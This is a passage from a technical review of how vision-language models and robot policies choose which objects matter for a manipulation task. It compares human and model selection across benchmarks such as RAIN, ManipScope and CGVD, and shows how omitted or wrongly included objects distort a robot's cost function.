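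Here p_i is the share of all fragments that group i contains, and p(y|i) describes how the group's relevance is spread over the tasks y. D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two such spreads differ and is zero when they are identical. Merging two groups that matter for the same tasks therefore loses almost no information about the tasks. After each merge Clio recalculates the weights, and it stops when merging loses more than a set fraction of that information.

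In one test scene, Clio treated a pile of sauce packets as one object when given the task "get condiment packets", because every packet was relevant to that task. When given separate tasks for hot sauce and Grey Poupon mustard, it divided the pile by type. Grouping objects by relevance can fail when a robot has to lay a table. A fork and a knife are about equally relevant to that task, so Clio may merge them even though they belong on opposite sides of the plate.

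Maggio and colleagues compared Clio with an earlier mapping method whose output they filtered by task. Clio's share of correct candidate objects was at least twice as high in a cubicle, an office and an apartment. It found more of the right objects than the earlier method in the cubicle (89% against 78%) but fewer in the apartment (35% against 41%). When a four-legged robot used Clio's map for 21 grasps, Clio picked the wrong object once.

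Maggio and colleagues chose only test tasks with an unambiguous set of correct objects to keep the scoring objective, so the results don't cover cases where two people would divide the scene differently. They also set the relevance threshold and the stopping point, so they still made part of the decision about size.

### When the target changes

With Vision-Click-Action, the operator can cancel a choice by resetting before the gripper closes. The arm then stops and returns to its waiting position, where it stays until the next click. Kim and colleagues had to train the policy to do this by keeping the idle time before each click in the demonstrations.

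When the user gives only a sentence, the model has to work out the sequence of targets, because people rarely spell it out. In Xu and Wu's study, instructions for tasks with three or more moves described only about a fifth as many separate moves as the task required. For example, "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" is a single phrase but may require three moves.

VLAs handle this compression badly. Describing several moves together lowered π0.5's success rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, even when the prompt referred to objects directly. π0-FAST succeeded in 8.2% of tasks with several moves when it received all the commands in one prompt, and in 19.5% when it received the same commands one at a time.

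These results support placing a VLM between the user and the policy to give the policy one target at a time. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them*, the VLM plans the task and points to the objects at the start. It points to the same objects again during the task to update the targets if anything has moved, and a separate query about the camera images determines when to start the next step. A mistake in that query could send the robot to the next object too early, even if the VLM had identified every object correctly.

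How often the choice must be updated depends on what the policy can keep track of by itself. In *ROCKET-1*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks. Their agent receives the game's image, a mask of the object to act on and a label for the type of action, such as mining or approaching. Molmo, a VLM that can answer with points in an image, supplied the points, and SAM 2 turned them into masks.

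When Molmo chose the target every third frame, the agent successfully hunted a particular sheep in 84% of attempts. When Molmo chose only every 30 frames (1.5 seconds of play), with no masks in between, the agent never succeeded. Having SAM 2 track the sheep between these choices raised success to 91%, so the agent needed a continuous mask but not frequent choices from the VLM.

For longer tasks, GPT-4o chose each new target. To get obsidian, for instance, the agent had to find water, fill a bucket, find lava, pour the water on it and mine the obsidian that forms. The agent succeeded in half of its 20 attempts, while the earlier systems it was compared with never did.

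*ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lets a user mark the target once, by drawing a mask over it in a view from their own position. The agent then has to recognise the same object from wherever it stands. Trained only to imitate human players, the agent had an average success rate of 65% on three tasks. This rose to 94% when it was also trained to predict where the marked object was and whether it was in view.

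In one demonstration, a person marked a hay bale behind a house. The agent could see only the house at first, but it went around and found the bale. In another, it went to the marked tree rather than a similar one nearby. These two demonstrations are the only evidence with a human user, because Molmo and SAM supplied the masks for the benchmark scores. On long approaches, the agent's estimate of the object's position tended to drift, so a user may have to mark the object again even if the first mask was correct.

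### People and models choosing for the same system

The *ROCKET-1* experiments also tested the same policy with targets chosen by a person and by a model. Over 12 tasks with 32 attempts each, the policy succeeded in 95% of attempts when a skilled player chose the targets and in 82% when Molmo did. The gap varied widely between tasks. On one navigation task, the success rate was 97% with either set of targets, but on one task that involved interacting with an object, it was 91% with the player's targets and 50% with Molmo's.

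The player could step in at any moment, whereas Molmo answered at fixed intervals, so the 13-point difference reflects timing as well as the quality of the choices. However, Cai and colleagues made Molmo's job easier by writing a prompt for each task, so it had to find the target in the image but did not have to infer it from a vague request. Molmo dates from 2024, and a current VLM would probably do better.

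*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) compared selection by people, by GPT-4, and by people who corrected GPT-4. Its method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), starts from a command such as "bring me something to drink water out of". The person or model lists every type and colour of object that would fit, out of 29 types and 81 colours and textures. The system generates training scenes from this list, masks out everything else, and trains a policy on 10 to 50 demonstrations.

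GPT-4 made its list by answering yes or no for each type and colour, without seeing an image. Eighteen participants typed their lists into a file, from scratch in one condition and starting from GPT-4's answers in the other.

Across 13 scenarios, policies based on the three kinds of list performed similarly and needed fewer demonstrations than policies trained without a list. Using GPT-4 took much less of the participants' time than writing lists by hand (p < 0.001). Part of that saving comes from how participants had to enter the lists. "Bring me the heart" allows any colour, so a participant working from scratch had to enter all 81, whereas marking a heart in a picture takes one click. The study shows that GPT-4 is much faster than filling in a form by hand, but not that it is faster than marking objects in a picture.

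The standard of correctness is also open to question, because the paper's first three authors defined the "true" lists that the test scenes came from. Their list for "a consonant with a warm color on it" leaves out the letter T, which was available and which GPT-4 included. GPT-4 made mistakes too, such as including plain yellow in its list for "a vowel with multiple colors on it".

The LGA experiments tested only some of the decisions that a user makes with a mask. GPT-4 chose object types and colours but never had to pick one heart from several identical ones. The simulator supplied perfect outlines, so the size of each object was known. In the two scenarios with an obstacle, the command named it ("sweep the block without touching the pan"), so neither the participants nor GPT-4 had to identify an unmentioned obstacle. Peng and colleagues also tried the method on a real four-legged robot,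 where most failures occurred because the software found an object but could not describe it well enough for the language model to select it.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. The Minecraft tasks require a particular object, such as a sheep in the right-hand pen rather than the left, and Xu and Wu collected instructions from people who had no list to fill in. Researchers have also extended LGA to preference-conditioned abstraction, in which the language model infers an individual user's unstated preferences. A full comparison would need people and a current VLM to mark the target, the destination, the obstacles and the things to leave alone in the same real scenes, and none of these studies did this.

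## What do experiments show when the model makes the choice?

A simulator has the exact position of every object, so researchers can run a policy with ground-truth masks, then run it again from the same starting scenes with masks that a VLM and a segmentation model produce. The difference in success rate measures how much the models' mistakes hurt performance. This test is narrower than a full comparison between people and VLMs. *RAIN* reports a test of this kind, with 5,000 attempts for each source of masks.

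### One policy, two sources of masks

RAIN's policy carries out one subtask at a time. It receives the camera images, a type of action such as grasping, and a mask of the region to act on, but never the instruction. It can also take a mask of the destination, because the best way to hold a wine bottle, for example, depends on whether it is going onto a rack or on top of a cabinet.

The VLM Qwen3.5 and SAM 3 produce these inputs by the usual sequence of naming objects, drawing masks, choosing among them and tracking the choice. Qwen plans once, at the start, splitting "put the mug on the tray" into two subtasks, grasping the mug and releasing it at the tray. SAM 3 proposes masks for each name in every camera's view. Qwen then picks the mask that best fits each subtask, using position to tell similar objects apart, and SAM 3 tracks it. After that, the system queries Qwen only when it needs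 to find a target again.

A small network attached to the policy estimates whether the current subtask is complete, and the robot moves on to the next one when two estimates in a row exceed 0.7.

The researchers trained the policy on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They tested it on those tasks and on LIBERO-Analogy, their own set of 60 new tasks that reuse the same skills. The *Adapt* tasks change the goal, the objects or the layout, and the *Compose* tasks join learned skills into longer sequences. The *Decompose* tasks require only part of a sequence that the robot learned as a whole, and an attempt can fail if the robot continues with the rest. The table gives success rates for the same policy with ground-truth masks and with masks from three VLMs, each paired with SAM 3.

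| Tasks | Ground-truth masks | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 93.6% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.0% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Goal | 95.2% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.4% |
| LIBERO Long | 93.6% | 82.4% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| **LIBERO, all** | 95.4% | 90.7% | 89.7% | 87.1% |
| Adapt | 62.4% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Compose | 37.1% | 31.0% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
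| Decompose | 82.7% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| **LIBERO-Analogy, all** | 60.7% | 53.9% | 53.5% | 55.6% |

With the smaller Qwen, the models' mistakes lowered scores by 4.7 points on LIBERO and 6.8 on LIBERO-Analogy. On the long LIBERO tasks, they lowered scores by 11.2 points.

Correct masks would prevent only about one in seven of the failures on the new LIBERO-Analogy tasks. The policy failed in 46.1% of attempts with Qwen's masks and in 39.3% with perfect masks.

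The system also did better than VLAs that select objects internally, the best of which (MolmoAct2) succeeded in 35.3% of LIBERO-Analogy attempts. But the masks were not the only reason. RAIN's training added synthetic movements toward objects other than the one in each demonstration, and without them the policy succeeded in only 32.6% of attempts, even with ground-truth masks. On the Adapt tasks, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 57.1% of attempts, better than RAIN with Qwen's masks but worse than RAIN with correct ones.

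### What the gap is made of

Several kinds of error can contribute to the 6.8-point gap. Qwen can pick the wrong mug, but SAM 3 can also fail to propose the right one, or propose it and lose track of it later. Qwen also plans the subtasks, so if the runs with ground-truth masks followed a correct plan, its planning errors are part of the gap too. The published results do not count these errors separately, so the share caused by choosing the wrong objects is unknown.

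The experiments do include a score for mask quality, which averages how much each mask overlaps the correct one and how accurately it follows the outline. A mask scores close to zero if it is on the wrong mug, or if it started on the right mug and drifted onto the table, so the score can't distinguish bad choices from bad tracking.

Mask quality also poorly predicts how much success the robot loses. With the smaller Qwen, the masks scored similarly on LIBERO Goal (55.9%) and LIBERO Long (57.8%), but success fell by 4 points on Goal and 11.2 points on Long. The masks scored lowest on Decompose (49.4%), where the robot still succeeded in 77.5% of attempts, so it can often succeed with a rough mask.

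The RAIN researchers attribute the large loss on long tasks to tracking, since every subtask has to succeed and a long attempt gives the tracker more chances to lose an object behind something else. The results fit that explanation fairly well. On the three other LIBERO suites, the policy with Qwen's masks kept about 97% of the successes it had with correct masks. If a long task were equivalent to two short ones in a row, the policy should keep about 95% on long tasks, but it kept only 88%, which suggests that something gets worse as an attempt goes on.

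The three VLMs scored within 1.6 points of each other on the long tasks, but differed by up to 6.6 points on LIBERO Object. They all use SAM 3's tracker, which would explain the similar results on the long tasks, but they may also make the same mistakes in choosing objects.

The larger Qwen did no better than the smaller one, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Cosmos-Reason2, which Nvidia built for reasoning about physical scenes, was clearly better than both on Adapt and clearly worse on LIBERO Object. None of the three has more than 9 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how a leading VLM would do.

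In simulation, the VLMs also received a catalogue of the objects with names, alternative names and reference pictures. A household robot would lack such a catalogue, and without it, wrong choices would probably cause a larger share of failures.

### Choosing between objects with the same name

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, made a similar comparison without a separate planner or tracker. Their policy receives the instruction, the camera images, and a copy of the head camera's image with a dot marking the target or the spot where the robot should place something. The 14 simulated household tasks use instructions such as "reach the second tool from the left", so an object's name alone often doesn't identify the target.

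The researchers trained the policy with correct dots from the simulator, then tested it on 469 new arrangements with dots from different sources. They counted both completed tasks and attempts in which the robot at least headed for the right target.

| Result | No dot (policy trained without one) | Dot from Qwen3.5-4B | Dot from Qwen3.5-9B | Dot from Molmo2-8B | Dot from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
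| Headed for the target or completed the task | 41.6% | 48.8% | 47.3% | 47.1% | 60.3% |
| Completed the task | 27.9% | 34.1% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 44.8% |

A VLM's dot improved results over no dot, but only 29 to 39% as much as a correct dot did. The gap between the VLMs and the simulator is about 12 points, nearly twice RAIN's gap on LIBERO-Analogy, and here it comes more directly from the choice of target. It may still overstate how much wrong choices hurt performance, because the policy was trained only with correct dots and so had no practice handling wrong ones.

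Chen and colleagues also scored the VLMs' pointing by itself, on 1,240 queries. The best of five open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, put its point inside the correct region 44.8% of the time, compared with 38.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. The robot still did about equally well with either model's dots.

In another of their tests, the robot often failed to act on a correct choice. They put the policy back in scenes from its training but asked for a different object. Without a dot, it committed to a wrong object in 70% of 700 attempts. With a correct dot, the rate was still 43.9%, presumably because the policy had learned to associate each scene with a particular movement. Vision-Click-Action's arm sometimes took the ring next to the one the operator had clicked, but this policy went to an unmarked object far more often.

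### Painting out everything else

A mask can also hide the objects that nobody selected. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* tests such a filter, CGVD, which works with an existing VLA without retraining. Instead of a VLM, CGVD uses a fixed rule, which puts the spoon, the towel and the robot on a list of things to keep. A second list names things that may be lying around, such as a spatula, a fork or a knife.

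SAM 3 looks for everything on both lists. The filter subtracts the regions to keep, with a safety margin around them, from the regions to remove. An image-editing network then paints over the remaining regions with plausible background. This takes about five seconds before the robot moves. On later frames the filter reuses the cleaned-up background, which adds about a tenth of a second per step. The picture becomes out of date if one of the hidden objects moves.

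The difficult part is that SAM 3 considers each name separately, so it may accept a spatula as a "spoon". CGVD guards against this with a *genuineness score*:

$$g(s) = \sigma_{\text{keep}}(s) - \max_{d}\,\sigma_{\text{remove}}(d)$$

Here s is a region that SAM 3 has labelled as the target, and σ_keep is SAM 3's confidence in that label. The second term is its highest confidence in any label from the removal list for an overlapping region d. In the paper's example, SAM 3 labels a spatula as a spoon with confidence 0.6 and as a spatula with confidence 0.9, so its genuineness g is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. The filter then multiplies 1 + g by the confidence in the target label, giving the spatula a score of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A real spoon with confidence 0.8 as a spoon and 0.3 as a fork would score 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The filter keeps only the region with the highest score, so it would keep the spoon and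 discard the spatula.

This check relies on the removal list. If "spatula" were missing from the list, nothing would lower the spatula's score, and the choice between the spatula and the spoon would depend on confidence alone.

The researchers tested the filter in simulation with the VLA π0, running 200 attempts per condition. With 18 distractors that resembled the spoon, π0 succeeded in 43.0% of attempts without the filter and 77.5% with it. When the filter ran without the target check, the success rate was only 65.0%, because the filter sometimes painted out the real spoon.

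How the filter hid objects mattered more than the check. When it filled the removed regions with a flat average colour, success was 56.5%. Of the 34.5 points the filter added, the target check accounts for 12.5 and realistic painting for 21. In BYOVLA too, a correct list of irrelevant objects helped or hurt depending on how much of the image the system edited.

The filter was less useful when the distractors were other spoons. For "put spoon with green handle on towel", it raised success from 57% to 73% when there were four distractors, but when there was only one, success was 69% with the filter and 74% without it. A five-point difference over 200 attempts could easily be chance, so the filter probably makes little difference until there is a fair amount of clutter.

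When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, removing the clutter made the results consistently worse. The unfiltered policies did slightly better with a moderate number of extra objects than with none. The researchers suggest that a bare table was less like the policies' training scenes, which were full of objects, and that painting over the clutter sometimes distorted the scene. Even a correct selection of the objects that matter to the task can harm a policy that uses the rest of the image. OBEYED-VLA avoided part of this problem by fine-tuning its policies on filtered images.

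### How clutter affects the VLM

Distractors also affect the VLMs that are meant to protect robots from them. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) extracted the nouns from questions about pictures, used an object detector to find those objects, and blacked out the rest of each picture. With the blacked-out pictures, two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL, scored 1 to 3 points higher on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present, and about 1 point higher on CV-Bench, which includes questions about where objects are.

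In one cluttered room, LLaVA missed a remote control, and its internal signals pointed strongly to "phone". When the irrelevant objects were blacked out, the signals shifted to "remote" and LLaVA answered correctly.

To find the source of the interference, Dev and colleagues encoded each picture twice, once intact and once with the background blacked out, and combined the two encodings. Qwen-2.5-VL scored 81.5% on POPE when the encoding of the relevant objects came from the intact picture and that of the background came from the blacked-out version. With the sources swapped, it scored 79.1%, close to the 78.7% for the untouched picture. The researchers conclude that most of the interference arises in the language model, after the vision network has encoded the picture. For LLaVA on CV-Bench, though, the two combinations differed by only 0.2 points.

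Some of the gain on POPE may come from the detector. If a question asks about an object that isn't there and the detector finds nothing, the VLM presumably receives an almost entirely black picture, and "no" becomes the obvious answer. This objection applies less to the gains on CV-Bench, but those gains are small. Both VLMs are also well behind current ones.

Blacking out the irrelevant objects helps the VLM, but using this to select objects is circular, because someone must already know which ones are irrelevant. Here the nouns in the question identified the relevant objects, but a robot's instruction may leave out objects that matter.

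The same paper tests another way to separate objects: the vision network compresses the picture into a few "slots", ideally one for each object. VLMs that received slots did worse than VLMs that received all the patches. On RefCOCO, a test of finding a described object, a VLM with DINOv2 patches scored 67.4 and the best slot-based VLM scored 45.1. Compressing the picture into slots discards details such as position, which a robot needs to pick the right mug.

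#### Asking a VLM to ignore the background

*Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (Nikulin, Zisman et al., 2026) examines whether VLMs can separate the movements that matter from those that don't. Most videos of people and robots come without a record of motor commands, so a *latent action model* is trained to infer the actions from the images. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. If people are walking in the background, the code ends up describing their movement as well as the robot arm's.

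The researchers deliberately created this problem by playing real-world videos behind a simulated arm in ten tasks, and success fell almost to zero. Success recovered when the networks still saw frames with the videos but had to predict the same frames without them, so the failures came from what the networks had to predict.

Clean versions don't exist for ordinary video, so the researchers used a VLM to approximate them. They gave the VLM each frame with a prompt and had the latent action model predict the VLM's internal summary of the next frame instead of the frame's pixels. If the summary leaves out the background, the code no longer needs to describe it. With the best VLM, Molmo, success with distractors present rose up to sixfold.

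Newer VLMs were not reliably better at this. InstructBLIP, from 2023, produced more useful summaries than Pixtral, from 2024, or Gemma-3, from 2025. A version of Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason with extra training on robotics data had no clear advantage either. Molmo's lead probably comes from its training data, because two versions with different language models both did well. These results are a reason not to choose a VLM by its release date or general reputation. They are little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because all of the models tested are fairly small and open.

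Of the eight prompts tested, the best across models was an instruction not to describe the background and to focus on the robot arm and the task's object. It did better than prompts such as "Segment a robot". But the sixfold gain is relative to a latent action model that used no VLM, so it doesn't show how much the instruction to ignore the background contributed. Because the prompt also named the object, the VLM had to separate it from its surroundings but didn't have to work out which object mattered.

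Nikulin and colleagues considered using masks instead but decided they would not be enough. Even if an arm is perfectly segmented, its colour in the image changes with the light and its shape changes when the camera moves, so a model that predicts its pixels would have to account for both. A masked planning cost that compares embeddings should be less sensitive to these changes, but may still be affected by them.

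### Scoring the choice itself

Task success remains the main measure in this field. *RAIN* also reports mask quality, but the CGVD experiments measure only success. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), one task tests object selection by having the robot pick up a cube of a named colour. The only measure is whether the attempt succeeded, so grasping the wrong cube gets the same score as dropping the right one.

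A model can also have a high success rate without making any selection. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran VLAs on the standard LIBERO tasks without an instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of them and π0.5 completed 51.7%, because the models could often infer the task from the scene alone. The researchers' own benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps LIBERO's layouts but changes the instruction, and it measures whether the gripper touches the requested object separately from whether the robot finishes the task. π0.5 did best of the three VLAs in the main comparison, touching the requested object in 30.8% of attempts and finishing the task in 13.2%. It touched the object from the original training task in 65.6% of attempts.

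Other recent benchmarks also separate choice from skill. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) records whether the robot grasped anything, whether its hand ended up within 5 cm of the requested object, and whether it was holding that object at the end. A robot that nearly always grasps something but seldom the requested object has a selection problem. *GeoMind* (2026) compares systems whose movements follow a script. The scripted robot completed 99.3% of the tasks when given correct targets, but between 4.0% and 16.9% when VLM-based systems had to find the targets. The paper treats this gap as evidence that wrong targets cause many of the failures, but allows that execution problems may contribute.

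*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of object choice. It evaluated twelve robot policies in simulated scenes where the instruction determines which object to pick. In 84.6% of the 9,587 failures, the robot moved a distractor by more than 5 cm.

A robot can move the right object once by luck, so they also replayed each starting scene with a different instruction for each object in it, and counted the scene as passed only if the robot moved the right object first every time. With k objects, a robot that ignored the instruction and chose at random would pass with probability 1/k^k, which is 25% for two objects and under 4% for three. Averaged over their ten scenes, it would pass 16% of the time. Ten of the policies together passed 3.9% of 1,000 trials (the other two were unsuited to the test). These policies did worse than chance because they kept going for the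 same object regardless of the instruction. On three of the training tasks, that object was always moved first in the demonstrations.

An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6, which controlled the robot through software tools, passed 44 of 50 trials. Li and colleagues then let it choose the object for DM0.5, a policy that had passed none of the 30 trials in three of the scenes. The agent moved the open gripper to the object and handed control to DM0.5. It went to the correct object in all 80 attempts, and with this help, DM0.5 passed 16 of the 30 trials. The remaining errors occurred after the handover.

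These results suggest that a leading VLM can choose almost perfectly between a few blocks or cups, but they don't show that it could do so in a full kitchen. In Chen and colleagues' household scenes, programs written by GPT-6 and by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 committed to a wrong object in about 23% of attempts. The programs relied on a smaller model, Molmo2-8B, to point to objects, so some of those errors came from Molmo2.

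These benchmarks all score which object the model chooses to move or reach, and sometimes which destination it chooses. None of them tests whether a VLM would list the kettle as an obstacle or the wine glass as something to leave alone. They also give the robot its goal in words, so they do not measure how well a VLM selects objects from a goal image.

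## How does a wrong choice of objects give the robot a wrong goal?

A planner or policy usually gets no information about which objects the user meant except the selection it receives. If that selection is wrong, the robot will do the wrong thing even if every later step works perfectly. The benchmarks for object choice mostly count one kind of mistake, going for the wrong object, but there are at least six. The table illustrates them with the task of putting the mug on the tray on the kitchen counter.

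| Error | Example | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instance | The mask covers the neighbouring mug | The robot puts the wrong mug on the tray, and its own score shows nothing wrong |
| Omitted obstacle | The kettle is missing from the selection | The arm hits the kettle, or the planner finds no plan |
| Omitted object that should stay put | The wine glass is missing | The robot may push the glass aside if that makes the task easier |
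| Irrelevant object included | The selection contains a tea towel that someone has moved since the goal photo | The robot spends effort on putting the towel back |
| Wrong grouping | One mask covers the mug and its saucer | The robot tries to move both |
| Drifting mask | The mask slides from the mug to the table as the arm passes in front | The arm heads for the wrong place partway through the task |

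Picking the wrong instance is often a failure of perception. *RAAG* (2026) measured how often SAM 3 put its mask on the correct object in scenes from robot tasks. SAM 3 was correct 87.0% of the time overall but only 73.4% on LIBERO. Fine-tuning about 3% of its parameters on LIBERO recordings raised its LIBERO accuracy to 99.8%. A mask counted as correct if its overlap with the right object was at least half of the area the two covered together, so some misses may have been badly drawn masks on the right object. The test scenes resembled the fine-tuning scenes, so accuracy would probably be lower in an unfamiliar kitchen.

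Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, measured the effect of leaving an obstacle out of the selected objects. They trained policies in simulation to place a can, with and without an obstacle in the way, using 100 demonstrations for each task. A policy that received only the 3D points of the selected objects and the arm succeeded in 84% of attempts when the path was clear and 7% when the obstacle was there. A policy that received the whole image without masks succeeded in 82% and 75%, so the obstacle itself made the task only a little harder.

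Qi and Yang's own system uses soft masking, adding a learned signal to the patches inside each mask. It scored 86% on the clear path and 83% with the obstacle. Another soft-masking method, which attached the masks to the image as extra channels, scored 77% with the obstacle in a tidy scene but 3% once the researchers added clutter.

Including an irrelevant object usually wastes time, but it can also make the robot move things nobody asked it to move. *StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to decide which objects a robot should clear away before a VLA policy starts work. The VLM looks at earlier trials with various sets of distractors and finds the sets with the highest success rate. In a new scene, it keeps the largest of these sets that is entirely present, and the robot removes the other distractors. This raised success by an average of 40 percentage points across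 three real tasks and added about 200 seconds to each run. But the rule also removes any distractor that was absent from the earlier trials. If those trials didn't include a wine glass, for example, the robot would move one even if it would not have affected the policy.

Wrong grouping matters most when the planner can't undo it. Liao and colleagues let the VLM merge objects as well as drop them. Their task planner treats a merged stack as a single object, carried by whatever is at the bottom, and cannot separate it. Merging saves work when two blocks already sit on a tray that has to move. But if the VLM merged the mug with its saucer, no plan could put the mug on the tray by itself.

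If the mask drifts during an attempt, the robot's goal changes, and its reward can increase. Shahriar and colleagues' reward, for example, would increase if the mask slipped from the mug to a larger patch of table, even if the arm were no closer to the mug.

### A vase left out and a phone left in

A constructed example with invented numbers shows how an omission changes the robot's choice of plan. Suppose a robot has to move a cup, and it scores each plan by

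$$C = \sum_{i\in S} w_i d_i^2 + E$$

where S is the set of selected objects, d_i is how far object i ends up from its intended position in metres, w_i is the object's weight (1 for every object here), and E is the effort of the movement. Like the masked cost, this formula ignores everything outside the selection.

Two plans both leave the cup 0.02 m from its goal. Plan A takes a short route, with an effort of 0.05, but shoves a vase 0.3 m along the table. Plan B goes around the vase, with an effort of 0.08.

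| | Cup error | Effort | Vase error | Cost with vase omitted | Cost with vase counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.09 | **0.0504** | 0.1404 |
| Plan B | 0.0004 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.0804 | **0.0804** |

If the goal omits the vase, the robot picks plan A. It may have seen the vase and predicted exactly where it would end up, but the goal doesn't penalize moving it. Adding the vase to the goal makes the robot pick plan B instead.

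Counting the vase still does not fully protect it. Plan B takes 0.03 more effort than plan A, so the robot would still prefer a route as short as plan A's if that route pushed the vase less than about 0.17 m, the square root of 0.03. The formula also measures only distance, so a vase that tips over and breaks without moving far adds little to the cost.

Now suppose the VLM makes the opposite error and includes a phone that the user has moved 0.5 m since taking the goal photo. Leaving the phone alone adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the cost of every plan, whereas returning it to its position in the photo adds 0.10 for effort. With the vase counted, plan B has a cost of 0.3304 if the robot leaves the phone alone and 0.1804 if it puts the phone back. The robot therefore puts it back, undoing something the user did on purpose.

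A builder can't make the robot safe just by selecting every object in view, because different objects can need different reference positions. The vase's error is its distance from where it stands now, which discourages the robot from moving it, while the phone's error is its distance from where it was in the photo, which encourages the robot to move it. If the phone's reference were also its present position, including it would do no harm. A VLM that returns only a list of relevant objects doesn't specify their reference positions, and a cost function that compares everything with the goal photo uses the photo position for every object.

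### The same omission in three systems

What an omission does also depends on where the selection enters the system. Liao and colleagues used the same VLM, GPT-4o, to simplify scenes for three kinds of robot software. The consequences of leaving an object out were different in each:

- In the task planner, omitted objects stay in the collision checks at fixed positions, but the planner can't move them. Forgetting the wine glass is therefore fairly harmless, because the robot still avoids it. Forgetting a kettle that the robot must move out of the way may leave the planner with no solution.
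- In a controller that plans pushes, omitting an object removes it and its contacts from the physical model. The controller then plans as if the object were not there, even though the arm or the pushed object may hit it.
- For the VLA π0.5, an image editor paints omitted objects out of the camera view, so the policy may run into something it can't see.

When a real arm pushed objects through clutter, the controller succeeded in 80% of trials, but those successes were spread over several rounds, with the VLM revising its selection after a failure. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that the first selection may leave out contacts that matter. A failed plan shows that something is wrong, but Plan A in the vase example would give no such warning because it completes the task as the cost function defines it.

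Filtering the camera image is also risky because a policy may rely on parts of it that have nothing to do with the goal. *CodeGraphVLP* (2026), for example, blacks out everything except the objects relevant to the current step. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how existing VLAs perform when the target, the robot or the background is hidden during LIBERO tasks. The hidden region was filled with the colour of its surroundings, with black or with a coarse mosaic. The table gives the average success rate on intact images and the percentage points lost with each edit.

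| Edit | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | 86.6% | 69.5% | 96.2% |
| Target filled with surrounding colour | −76 | −48 | −60 |
| Target blacked out | −46 | −16 | −47 |
| Whole robot filled with surrounding colour | −56 | −69 | −18 |
| Background blacked out | −25 | −30 | −27 |
| Background turned into a mosaic | −8 | −3 | −5 |

Filling the target with the surrounding colour did more damage than blacking it out, probably because a black patch still shows the object's position and rough shape. The CGVD filter worked better when it painted realistic background over distractors than when it used a flat colour. But if such a filter mistakes the target for a distractor, the realistic background also hides where the target was.

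Hiding the robot made OpenVLA fail almost completely, so a list of things to keep in the image may need to include the arm, even though it is not part of the goal.

Blacking out the background lowered success by 25 to 30 points even though the target and the robot stayed visible. Shi, Ren and colleagues conclude that the policies use the scene's layout. The unfamiliar look of a mostly black image may also contribute, since the mosaic, which preserves the rough layout and colours, lowered success much less. Under either explanation, the robot has the right goal but fails more often at carrying it out.

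### When does leaving things out make optimisation harmful?

In the vase example, the robot does damage because it minimises its cost function well. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem in general. It describes the world by L attributes. A person's utility U rises with each attribute, but a constraint such as limited time or space prevents them all from reaching their maximum at once. The robot receives a *proxy*, a stand-in for U that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as close as possible to its highest achievable value.

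Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the limited resource this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the earlier state can't have been final.

A low value for the missing attributes may still be acceptable if the gains elsewhere are large enough. The second theorem says when it is not. Under two conditions, full optimisation of *any* incomplete proxy pushes the person's utility below any level one cares to name:

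1. For every utility level u, the set of achievable states with utility of at least u must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.
2. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. How low depends on the utility level in question.

The proof starts with the set of all achievable states whose utility is at least u. By compactness, one of these states has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy slightly by lowering an attribute the proxy leaves out, as long as that attribute can go lower. The highest proxy values therefore lie outside the set, where utility is below u.

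Diminishing returns are a common reason for the first condition to hold. As an attribute grows, further increases add less utility for the same use of the shared resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but whose proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two it includes, total utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level.

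A tabletop robot meets some of these conditions. Its goal is incomplete if the mask covers only a cup. Diminishing returns are also plausible, since moving a cup 1 mm closer to its target is worth very little to most people. A vase left out of the mask could fall and break, and that loss may well outweigh the benefit of moving the cup. But the possible damage on a table is limited, so the theorem's arbitrarily large loss does not apply. If the mask omits only a coaster, even the worst outcome is minor.

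The trade-off between attributes holds only for some objects. In the model, the robot can always do better on the proxy by giving up an attribute the proxy leaves out. But on a table, pushing the vase saves effort only if the vase is near the arm's path. Even plan A moves the vase only 0.3 m, because pushing it further would not help.

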